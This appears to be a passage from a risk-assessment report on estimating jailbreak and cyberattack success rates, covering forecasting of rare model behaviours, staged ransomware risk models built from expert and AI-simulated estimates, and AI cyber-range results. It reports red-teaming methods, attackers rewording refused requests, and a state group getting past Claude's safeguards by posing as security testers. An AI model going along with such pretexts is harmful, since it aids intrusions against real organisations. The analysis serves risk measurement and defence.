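SABER estimates the share of goals an attacker achieves by trying repeatedly. A developer about to release a model may instead worry that at least one of the millions of different queries users will send will reliably get dangerous information. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating this risk from a test of a few hundred or a few thousand queries, even if none of them succeeded.

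Jones and colleagues start with each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the query produces the harmful behaviour in a single response. A query that a model refuses in a test may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. A tester can estimate this probability by drawing many responses to the same query. With access to the probabilities the model assigns to each word, the tester can instead calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is. They mostly used this second method because it takes much less computation, although it counts only one wording of the answer.

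They then convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

which is higher for more dangerous queries. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as floods, implies that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

log *S*(ψ) ≈ *u*ψ + *v*.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, they extend the line to the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, then convert that score back into a probability.

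Suppose that the most dangerous 1% of queries in a test have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in 10^6, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least 1 in 10^5. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another sixth with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, to about 4.2 and then 3.5. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have a chance of about 1 in 3,000 per response, and an attacker who found it would probably succeed by sending it several thousand times.

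To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They hid most of the queries, made forecasts from the rest and compared the forecasts with the true worst case. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

That margin is so wide that a forecast of 1 in 10,000 would count as accurate if the truth were 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Across all the test sizes, the worst-query forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasting too high is safer than forecasting too low, but a developer would still have been falsely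 reassured about a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller and more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling whole responses and checking them for a key piece of dangerous information. They predicted whether the worst query would get that information more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases. This is accurate enough to help a developer decide where to test further, but not to check whether a product meets a legal limit.

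The main experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which are several generations older than the models in Franco's study. Newer models have had different safety training, and many products now add separate filters that the model's word probabilities don't reflect. The 86% is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the method is on a current product. A developer can check the method's accuracy on its own data by fitting the line to 100 queries, predicting the worst of 1,000 and comparing the prediction with the result.

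### When the attacker or the provider behaves differently

All these methods assume that future attempts will resemble the ones in the test. For a single goal, SABER also assumes that the attempts are independent, but repeated attempts are often less varied than they look. With the randomness setting at zero, Hughes and colleagues gained almost nothing by sending the same plain request 500 times, presumably because the model kept giving nearly the same answer. Biroli compared new variations of a request with repeated responses to the same variation, and his results imply that the repeated responses start to become less useful after roughly 2 to 15, depending on the model. If a tester uses a new variation for every attempt and the real attacker keeps resending a few, the extrapolated rate will be too high.

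The mix of attacks and goals may also change. Feng and colleagues stress that *a* and *b* describe one combination of attack, model, judge and set of goals. The extrapolated rate is too low if real attackers pursue easier goals than the tester chose, and too high if they pursue harder ones. A stronger attack can change the shape of the curve as well as its height. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that adding specially optimised text to requests changed the growth from a power law to an exponential on weaker models. Biroli suspects that such exponential growth comes from small sets of goals. Whatever the cause, a curve fitted to a weak attack underestimates the success rate of a strong one.

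Attackers who learn from each response cause the most serious underestimates. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attacks that depend on earlier answers, and Jones and colleagues test only attackers who don't adapt. An attacker who reads the first ten refusals and changes approach has a better chance on the eleventh attempt than on the first, but SABER uses the same chance for both. Adjusting *a* and *b* can't correct this, because the test provides no data on what the attacker would learn.

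Account bans and detection usually push the real rate below the extrapolated one. Suppose a provider closes an account after 20 suspicious requests and an attacker can obtain five accounts. The attacker then has 100 attempts, so the right figure from the worked example is 74%, even if a report includes the 89% figure for 1,000 attempts. If the provider also fixes the weakness after noticing the first account, the rate is lower still. But nobody can ban a person running a downloaded model on their own computer, so the 89% figure may be realistic for models with downloadable weights.

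A tester can't assume these errors cancel out, because a single extrapolated rate can be too low for one attacker and too high for another. A skilled attacker may learn quickly enough to succeed within 30 attempts and never trigger a ban, while a careless one may lose every account before making 30 attempts.

### When not to use an extrapolated rate

An extrapolated rate is a reasonable estimate for an attacker who repeats a known method automatically. An agency should not treat it as a limit on what a determined attacker could achieve, and needs adaptive testing to cover other kinds of attack. The agency should also stop using the rate after the vendor changes the model or its filters, because the rate was estimated from tests of the old system.

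SABER also needs some successes. If every attempt at every goal failed, the counts fit any distribution in which nearly all the chances of success are close to zero, so the method can't determine how fast the success rate would grow with more attempts. The tester should then report the upper bound from the rule of three. Jones and colleagues' method can still give a forecast, but only if the tester can measure elicitation probabilities far too small to show up in a single response.

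How far the forecast extends beyond the test also matters. Feng and colleagues checked predictions at ten times the number of attempts in the test, Biroli at 100 times the number of variations of each request, and Jones and colleagues at up to about 1,000 times the number of queries. Jones and colleagues think their method could extend to billions of queries, but their paper doesn't test this. An agency that can run the full number of attempts on even a fifth of the goals should do so and compare the result with the forecast. If nobody can run an attack even once, there is no curve to extend, so analysts have to build a model from expert judgement.

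## Modelling the chance of success when no test can be run

An analyst can model an attack that nobody can test by splitting it into stages, estimating the chance of success at each stage and calculating how often the whole attack would work. Murray and colleagues, a team led by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, built their nine cyberattack models this way in December 2025. They chose the scenarios, split each attack into stages, set a baseline without AI, picked benchmarks to indicate how capable an AI system is, asked experts for estimates and finally simulated the total.

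*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, counts this work among the few publications that AI risk modelling is based on. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion paper, researchers have often developed scenarios and numbers separately. Most structured work on scenarios has gone into safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

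### Scenarios and stages

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The attackers range from amateurs to the best cyber units of leading states. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that were common in past data and dropped unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates. They also dropped scenarios in which they expected AI to make no real difference, so their finding that AI raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

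They published the full working for one scenario. A criminal group of about ten people, with around $1 million, attacks companies of 75 to 250 employees. It gets in through a known flaw in internet-facing software, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as gaining entry or moving between machines. The team generally counted a tactic as a stage only if failing at it would stop the attack. They considered but rejected mapping every route through one typical company network, because no single network represents all the others and such detailed data is scarce. The broader stages are easier to find data for but harder to judge. For example, an attacker may have to move between machines several times, and the expert has to combine all those moves into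 one probability.

### The product rule and the OR rule

If every stage has to succeed, the chance that the attack succeeds is

P(attack) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(stage *n* | all earlier stages),

where the vertical bar means "given that". With five stages at 0.8 each, the result is 0.8^5, or 33%. At 0.9 each, it is 59%. A modest improvement at every stage therefore adds up to a large one overall, which is one way AI could matter even if it never transforms any single stage. Errors add up in the same way. If experts put each of nine stages a tenth too low, the final figure is about 61% too low.

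Now suppose that all five stages depend on one skill, which 80% of attackers have. Those who have it succeed at every stage and the rest fail at every stage, so the attack succeeds 80% of the time. The product rule still gives the right answer, 0.8 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.8, because anyone who passes the first stage is certain to pass the other four. An expert would wrongly enter 0.8 five times if they estimated the share of all attackers who could manage each stage, when the formula needs the share among those who passed the earlier stages. Murray and colleagues asked for the second quantity, but it is hard to keep in mind through dozens of estimates.

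Some stages offer alternatives. An attacker might gain administrator rights by exploiting a software flaw or by using a stolen password. If the attacker can try both and the two are independent, then

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B).

If an attacker can try both a software flaw with a 50% chance of working and a stolen password with a 40% chance, the OR rule gives a 70% chance that at least one works, assuming the two are independent. If the attacker has time for only one, the chance is 50% at best. It is also 50% if the password works only at companies where the software flaw would have worked too. When successes share causes, an analyst who assumes independence gets too low a figure from the product rule and too high a figure from the OR rule.

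### A baseline for ransomware

The team built the ransomware baseline from reports by security companies, government agencies and the press, and one expert reviewed the result. They set the chance of success at the preparation stage to 100%, since an attack that never starts doesn't count as an attempt, and this left nine stages to estimate.

| Stage | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
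|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Finding important systems and data | 85% | 70–95% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keeping control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copying data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypting the company's systems | 80% | 60–90% |

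Multiplying the most likely values gives a modelled attack success rate of 6.4%, which counts only complete successes. If a group steals the data but fails to encrypt the originals, the model records a failure with no damage, although the company would still have a serious problem.

Murray and colleagues then calculate the yearly damage from this kind of attack:

risk = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

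With 10 groups, 200 attempts each, a 6.4% chance and damage of about $0.8 million, the total is about $102 million a year.

The team reached the figure of 10 groups by narrowing down an estimated 700 criminal groups and individuals who carry out attacks with rented ransomware. They estimated that about 200 were groups of the right size, that 40% of these groups attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of the remainder both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the rest got in through software flaws. Some of these fractions came from surveys and others were assumptions. Other plausible fractions gave between 1 and 40 groups.

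The 200 attempts a year are a compromise between three estimates. The team estimated 150 from a group's working time, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income needed to keep a group together. For the 350, they multiplied three or four successes per person per year by ten people, then divided by an assumed success rate of 10%. But the finished model implies only about 13 successes per group per year (200 × 0.064), compared with the 35 used in that estimate. Some of the underlying sources count successes per "affiliate", which can mean a person or a whole group. If it means a group, the right number is closer to three or four successes per group, and 13 is too high.

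An attempt here means trying to exploit a flaw in a company's system, not just scanning the internet for vulnerable companies. The team found another source that puts ransomware attempts in 2022 at 493 million, or by their estimate about 160,000 per attacker. Defining attempts that broadly would bring the success rate close to zero for the same attackers and the same damage, so a modelled rate, like a measured one, depends on how attempts are defined.

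As a check, the team scaled up the model's ransom income to all ransomware attackers and got about $600 million a year, not far from a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This gives some reassurance about the result of multiplying the model's factors together, but it can't confirm each factor, because an overestimate of the number of attempts would offset an underestimate of the success rate. The check also leaves out recovery costs, which make up about 80% of the modelled damage.

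### From benchmark scores to attack stages

To estimate what AI changes, the researchers chose two benchmarks to measure how capable the AI is. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, with difficulty measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It has no good measure of difficulty, so the researchers had AI models rank its tasks and asked a security expert to check part of the ranking.

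Experts then estimated each factor for attackers who had an AI system that could solve a particular task and all the easier ones. They drew on BountyBench for the estimates for getting in, running code, gaining administrator rights, the number of attackers and the number of attempts. They drew on Cybench for moving between machines, encryption, extortion and damage.

The connection between a benchmark and what it is used to estimate is sometimes weak. Murray and colleagues used Cybench for ransom negotiations because it includes cryptography puzzles, and solving these might indicate how well an attacker can lock a victim's files. They accept that ransom size probably has little to do with performance on either benchmark. An AI system could solve every puzzle without being any better at persuading a company to pay.

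The model also assumes that no safeguards limit attackers' use of the AI's abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could multiply the risk by the chance of getting past the safeguards. Using a jailbreak success rate directly as this factor would understate the risk. If 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed, the risk falls by less than 99%, because an attacker can keep trying, reuse one jailbreak for many attacks, or download an AI model that has no working safeguards.

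### What the experts were asked, and what they answered

A smaller study in March 2025 had tested the approach on a single stage. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked how likely a criminal group was to create and deploy working malware against a large American company. Professional forecasters put the baseline without AI at 25%. Experts then saw five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours, and estimated the probability if the group had AI that could solve each one. The averages suggested 30–35% with the AI of the time and 40–65% with AI that could solve the hardest tasks.

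These figures come from very few people. The organisers invited twenty experts, eleven accepted, and seven completed all the tasks. The analysis then excluded two who had misunderstood the question. Participants had only 15 minutes for each task, and some felt pushed towards higher numbers because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

The experts worked in two separate groups. On the fourth task, the final estimates were 55–60% in one group and 33% in the other. Members of the first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Members of the second thought that real malware work is messier than puzzles, so success at puzzles is weak evidence of success at malware work. If the organisers had put everyone in one discussion, they might have got a narrower range and learned less, because agreement within a panel can come from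 the conversation as much as from the evidence.

For the December study, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The study used the IDEA protocol, a version of the Delphi method in which experts estimate separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For each factor and each level of AI, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Professional-standard forecasters led the discussion between the rounds. The protocol doesn't require the experts to agree, and the analysis keeps the differences between their estimates.

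Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates for even one scenario, covering ten factors at five levels of AI. To limit the work, the team didn't ask about stages with a baseline of 85% or more, where AI could add little.

The discussion produced some useful disagreements. Some experts expected AI to bring in new attackers by doing the technical work for them. Others replied that a bigger barrier for newcomers is getting accepted by a ransomware operator, and that one operator had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Experts also disagreed about whether AI that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating. Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same value at every level of AI.

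Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who differed from the group reported wider ranges, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. This measures how people respond to disagreement and can't show who was right, because nobody knows the true values.

### Simulated experts

In the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stood in for humans by playing five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. The team tested this substitute on ransomware against smaller companies, the only scenario with human estimates.

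The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human values on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it looks because the human and simulated experts started from the same baseline, and a stage that begins at 80% has little room to rise. The gap on quantities matters more because the formula multiplies them. If the number of attackers and the number of attempts were both 70% too low, the total would be 91% too low. The human estimates of the increase in total risk were far larger, in places more than ten times the simulated ones.

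The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. One AI model played all five roles, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they were right than agreement among five people with different careers would be. They sometimes predicted that AI able to solve harder tasks would help less, although the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too. The one human who reviewed the simulated values could catch absurd numbers but couldn't tell whether plausible ones were correct.

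### Simulating the total

Multiplying the best guesses gives one number and hides the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues therefore turned each expert's guess and range into a probability distribution and used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values. In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies them. An expert who expects a lot from AI at one stage may expect a lot at the others too, so mixing values from several experts in one run would cancel out high and low opinions and make the final range too narrow.

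For ransomware against smaller companies, 100,000 runs with the simulated experts' values gave these results:

| Result | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, AI of 2025 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15.1% |
| Chance of success, AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks | 1.3% | 4.4% | 17.6% |
| Yearly damage, AI of 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
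| Yearly damage, AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The 1.6% here can't be compared directly with the baseline of 6.4%, because the two figures come from different calculations. The 6.4% is the product of the most likely values for the stages, while the 1.6% is the peak of a lopsided distribution and lies well below that distribution's average. When the team compared averages from the same simulation, AI raised the chance of success in this scenario. For the same reason, the similar figures for yearly damage, $103 million with AI and $102 million at baseline, don't show that AI has almost no effect.

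The upper end of the damage estimate for the AI of 2025 is about 200 times the lower end. For comparison, the US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) reports that uncertainty of a factor of three to ten, or even more, is not unusual in mature risk assessments. An official could tell from the simulated range that the damage might plausibly exceed $1 billion, but not whether it is above or below $100 million.

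The range also leaves out some uncertainty. It covers the experts' doubts about average damage, but a few extreme attacks could account for much of the true average, and people are bad at judging rare catastrophes. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling extreme attacks separately.

### Two scenarios in which AI appears to lower the risk

In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the modelled risk fell when attackers used 2025 AI tools. The simulated experts thought this was because the tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which may be partly right. But they also acknowledged that a leading state could limit these problems, and an attacker can always stop using a tool that doesn't help.

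Murray and colleagues offer a second explanation, which comes from the arithmetic. Their baselines were often lopsided, with a long tail of high values, but the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more even ranges. For quantities, the method calculates the average as

average = (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6.

Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10, with limits of 1 and 40. The average is 13.5. If a simulated expert predicts that AI will have no effect, but gives narrower limits of 5 and 15, the average falls to 10. If the averages for the number of attempts and the damage per attack fell by the same proportion, the modelled risk would fall by about 60%, although nobody had predicted that AI would hinder the attackers.

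The drop in these two scenarios is therefore better evidence of a problem with the estimates than of AI making attackers less likely to succeed. The same problem may have reduced the increases in other scenarios, and it supports the team's advice against using the exact numbers for decisions. The team thinks relative comparisons, such as which risks deserve attention first, can already be useful. However, comparisons between scenarios need caution, because the simulated experts' ranges often don't match the baselines.

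### What goes out of date first

The "current AI" setting goes out of date fastest. In these results, it represents the AI of 2025. For Cybench, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55% of the tasks it attempted. For BountyBench, they used OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, which had solved five tasks, or 12.5%. Later models have passed those scores. The BountyBench figure was probably too low even in December 2025, because the public leaderboard didn't include the newest models, as the paper acknowledges.

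Because the experts gave estimates for several levels of AI ability, an analyst can enter a new benchmark score into the model and get a new risk estimate without assembling another panel. This works until AI solves the hardest task the experts considered. Beyond that point, two systems can differ greatly in ability and still get the same modelled risk, so somebody has to choose harder tasks and ask experts again.

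Turning a score into a level of AI also requires simplifying the results. The five BountyBench tasks that Codex solved ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47, and these ranks add up to 113. The team then counted up from the easiest task for as long as the ranks totalled no more than 113, which gave the first 14 tasks, with a total of 105. The model therefore treats Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of those 14 and three much harder ones.

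The baseline also goes out of date, though more slowly. The average ransom payment in one survey halved within a year, and police action in 2024 badly weakened LockBit, one of the groups on which the scenario is based. New data won't completely solve the problem, because as more criminals use AI, new statistics will cover attacks made with it, and nobody will be able to observe the baseline without AI.

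Other subjects have less data. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of incident reports, while experts on biological attacks mostly have to judge events that have never happened. It recommends panels that combine specialists in biosecurity, biological weapons and defence, and it also recommends training in how to express uncertainty. Training may help experts give ranges that better reflect their uncertainty, but they will still lack past cases to draw on.

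### Attackers who respond to defences

Security analysts argued about this kind of formula long before anyone applied it to AI. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government used a similar one for terrorism:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. Murray and colleagues' formula has the same structure but splits threat into the number of attackers and the number of attempts.

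Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the factors are correlated, that the inputs are subjective and that the resulting scores can't show how best to divide a defence budget. A ransomware example shows why the correlation matters. Suppose half of all groups choose targets carefully and make 50 attempts a year with a 20% chance of success, while the other half make 350 attempts with a 2% chance. The average group makes 200 attempts, and the average of the two success rates is 11%, so multiplying them gives 22 successes a year. But the careful groups get 10 successes and the hasty ones 7, for an average of 8.5. The correct rate to multiply by is the success rate per attempt, which is only 4.25% because most attempts come from the hasty groups. An expert who pictures a typical group will probably give an estimate closer to 11%.

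The National Research Council accepted the formula as a way to break risk into parts but called it "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. It contrasted terrorism with flooding, where engineers can estimate how often a river reaches a given height, how likely the flood wall is to fail and how much damage the water would do, and then compare their predictions with past floods. Unlike a river, an attacker looks for the weakest point, so strengthening one target changes the chance of an attack on another. The council found that conditional probabilities can deal with correlated factors, but that multiplication can't easily represent this kind of feedback.

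*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how the feedback can make even well-informed experts' predictions wrong. Suppose a defender publishes a ranking of five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker might avoid the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work, and choose the middle one. The ranking would then be wrong because the defender published it.

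Secrecy doesn't remove the problem. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect fully against one attack, which cuts the deaths from that attack to 100,000 if it succeeds, or partly against both, which cuts them to 200,000 for either. Because B is more likely to succeed, under the standard analysis the defender should protect fully against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, which has a 40% chance of happening. Full protection against B then saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000), while partial protection against both saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). The defender's probabilities were correct but didn't account for what the attacker could learn.

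Brown and Cox also point out that the chance of success depends on the attacker's patience. Someone who waits for an easy opportunity attacks less often, but each attack is more likely to succeed. Any estimate of that chance therefore reflects the attackers' choices as well as the defences. If AI helps criminals find easy targets, their success rate could rise even though no company has become less secure.

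How far these objections apply to the cyberattack models depends on the scenario and the use. Many groups carry out ransomware attacks every year, and past statistics already reflect how they chose their targets, so multiplication is a reasonable approximation for estimating damage under roughly the same conditions. It is much weaker for predicting the effect of a new defence. If smaller companies fixed their web-facing software faster, the model would show a lower chance of success and less damage, but real groups might switch to stolen passwords or larger companies. Espionage by a leading state is closer to the terrorism case, because there are few attackers, they can wait for years, and their targets respond.

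Murray and colleagues make each stage depend on the one before and on the AI's benchmark score, which captures some of the correlation between stages. They also paired scenarios with small and large targets to see whether AI would let attackers move up to larger ones, and found no clear sign of this for ransomware. They acknowledge that their models leave out defenders' reactions, partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Cox's alternative is to model the choices directly. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses among the defences. This requires knowing what attackers want and what they can find out, and data on criminal groups is already limited.

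### What explicit numbers make possible

The modellers' main defence is that explicit numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. If one analyst calls the risk of AI-assisted ransomware "high" and another calls it "moderate", they may not know whether they differ about the number of attackers, the chance of getting in or the size of the ransom. If they give a number for every stage, they can find out. The National Research Council similarly urged the government to record experts' assumptions and dissenting views, but it objected to trusting the figure produced by multiplying the estimates together.

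The pilot is good evidence for this defence. Its two groups differed by more than 20 percentage points on the fourth task because they disagreed on a specific question, whether solving security puzzles shows that AI can help with real malware. More puzzles won't settle that question, according to the pilot study. An experiment could help answer it by giving the same realistic work to people with and without AI and comparing the results. Tests of AI on simulated company networks can also replace some of the guesses, because they cover several linked stages at once.

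The defence works only if readers see the numbers for each stage. A policymaker who receives just the total can't tell a disagreement about evidence from an arithmetical artefact like the one in the espionage scenario. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues for quantitative thresholds that show when a risk is becoming intolerable, and proposes Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives. Murray and colleagues also use such a network, but theirs is too simple to work out, for instance, how failure at one stage should change the estimate for another. An agency that commissions such a model should ask for the value and range at every stage, each expert's reasons, and the total recalculated with the most disputed values set high and then low. If both totals lead to the same decision, the agency can make it without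 settling the dispute first; otherwise, it knows which stage to test.

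## Comparing test results and models with real attacks

There is very little direct evidence that measured or modelled attack success rates predict the outcomes of real attacks. To check a rate directly, someone would have to publish it in advance, then count how many real attacks were attempted afterwards and how many succeeded. Almost no such counts exist for attacks on AI systems or attacks that use them.

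Failed attacks mostly go unseen. When an AI office assistant ignores a hidden instruction in an email, the user gets a normal summary and nobody learns of the attempt. Victims of successful attacks may not notice them or may prefer to keep quiet. Even a complete list of successful attacks would not give a success rate without the number of attempts. Fifty known break-ins could mean a 10% success rate over 500 attempts or a 0.1% rate over 50,000. If victims report only one break-in in five, the true rate in either case is five times higher.

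Modelled rates are no easier to check. Murray and colleagues could compare their ransomware model's total income with a published estimate, but they had no field data for testing the 6.4% success rate.

Researchers can collect attack attempts with a honeypot, a decoy system that records attacks against it. *InferD* (2026) describes one that ran on a single machine for eight weeks and imitated the servers on which organisations run their own AI models. Many visitors sent only one request, and a substantial share belonged to services that routinely scan the whole internet. The researchers declined to generalise from one machine. A honeypot records failed attempts as well as successful ones, but a success against a decoy is weak evidence that the same attack would work on a defended system.

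### A simulated network that AI broke into every time

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a measured success rate for AI models acting as attackers. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. It represents a company that does sensitive research, and has stronger defences than AISI's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a computer connected to the network but no login details. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they had to obtain the scrambled password of the research section's main administrator.

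Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Leaving out unfinished runs can inflate a success rate if runs tend to stop when the model is struggling, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's missing run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

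Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. All the runs attacked the same network, so they measure how reliably the model breaks into Zero Energy but not what share of company networks it could break into.

AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the forecast applies only to an attacker who has already got round them. OpenAI's customers face more resistance. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Multiplying the network result by the remaining 8.5% wouldn't give a customer's success rate, because a break-in takes many requests and an attacker can reword the refused ones.

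Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security staff to respond to alarms. A good team might well have cut off the intruder in 15 hours, but how much difference defenders make varies a great deal. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes an exercise in which a red team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used the same methods against two infrastructure organisations at the same time. Staff at one caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines offline within 2 to 20 minutes. Nobody responded at the other. The red team took over both organisations' entire Windows domains, which control users' accounts and access. Two organisations are too few to calculate a rate, but the exercise is a reason not to assume that a security team would have stopped the AI.

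The set-up error, a wrongly configured router, let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Any run that used this shortcut skipped a stage. If the models would have passed that stage 60% of the time, and everything afterwards stayed the same, their success rate for the whole attack would have been about 60%. Finding the real figure would require a rerun.

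According to Zorz, the attack was also easier because AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords and the software lacked the latest security updates. The effect of the network's design is harder to judge. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most companies use, but it also had no employees to trick and no forgotten old servers, which often help real attackers. AISI gave the models no human help, and a skilled person might have made them faster or more successful. The 100% success rate is strong evidence that these models can carry out a long attack that their predecessor failed to complete, but because of these differences it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the rate in real attacks.

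Other tests of the same model gave much lower figures. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) on FrontierCyber, which uses real systems, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got through Zero Energy, solved 34 (15%). Scores also depend on the age of the test material. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, cites a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known software flaws, and 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The second number is a better guide for forecasting attacks on newly discovered flaws.

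### Whether Mythos Preview's scores meant practical gains

The same problem had come up in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, which imitated a small and weakly defended company. Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT that AISI could not tell from that test whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Governments were alarmed, but many security practitioners were not. Isaac Evans, head of the software security firm Semgrep, said in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that the model was a real technical advance but that the reaction went beyond what anyone knew about its use in the field.

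*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence on two separate skills, one of which is exploiting known flaws. For that skill, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. This is good evidence of a jump in test performance.

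The best models already scored close to the maximum on every benchmark for finding new flaws, so Epoch AI used field data instead. It counted the serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations that had used the model to secure their software. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the organisations were searching much harder than before. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

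Results from curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, support this doubt. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before, and Mythos Preview added one minor flaw and four false alarms. But curl is only one project, and less thoroughly checked software could easily have yielded more. Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain in finding flaws probably lay more in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Researchers could settle the matter by giving an older model and Mythos Preview the same code and budget.

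Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores and that no catastrophe had followed its release. This is weak evidence, partly because some comparisons used an early, less capable version of Mythos Preview. Attackers may also need months to adopt a new tool, and their quieter successes may never become public.

### Field counts with a known number of targets

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is one of the few public accounts of an AI-assisted attack that give a number of targets. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations. The group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of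 successful intrusions. If that means three to six, the success rate was about 10% to 20% per target.

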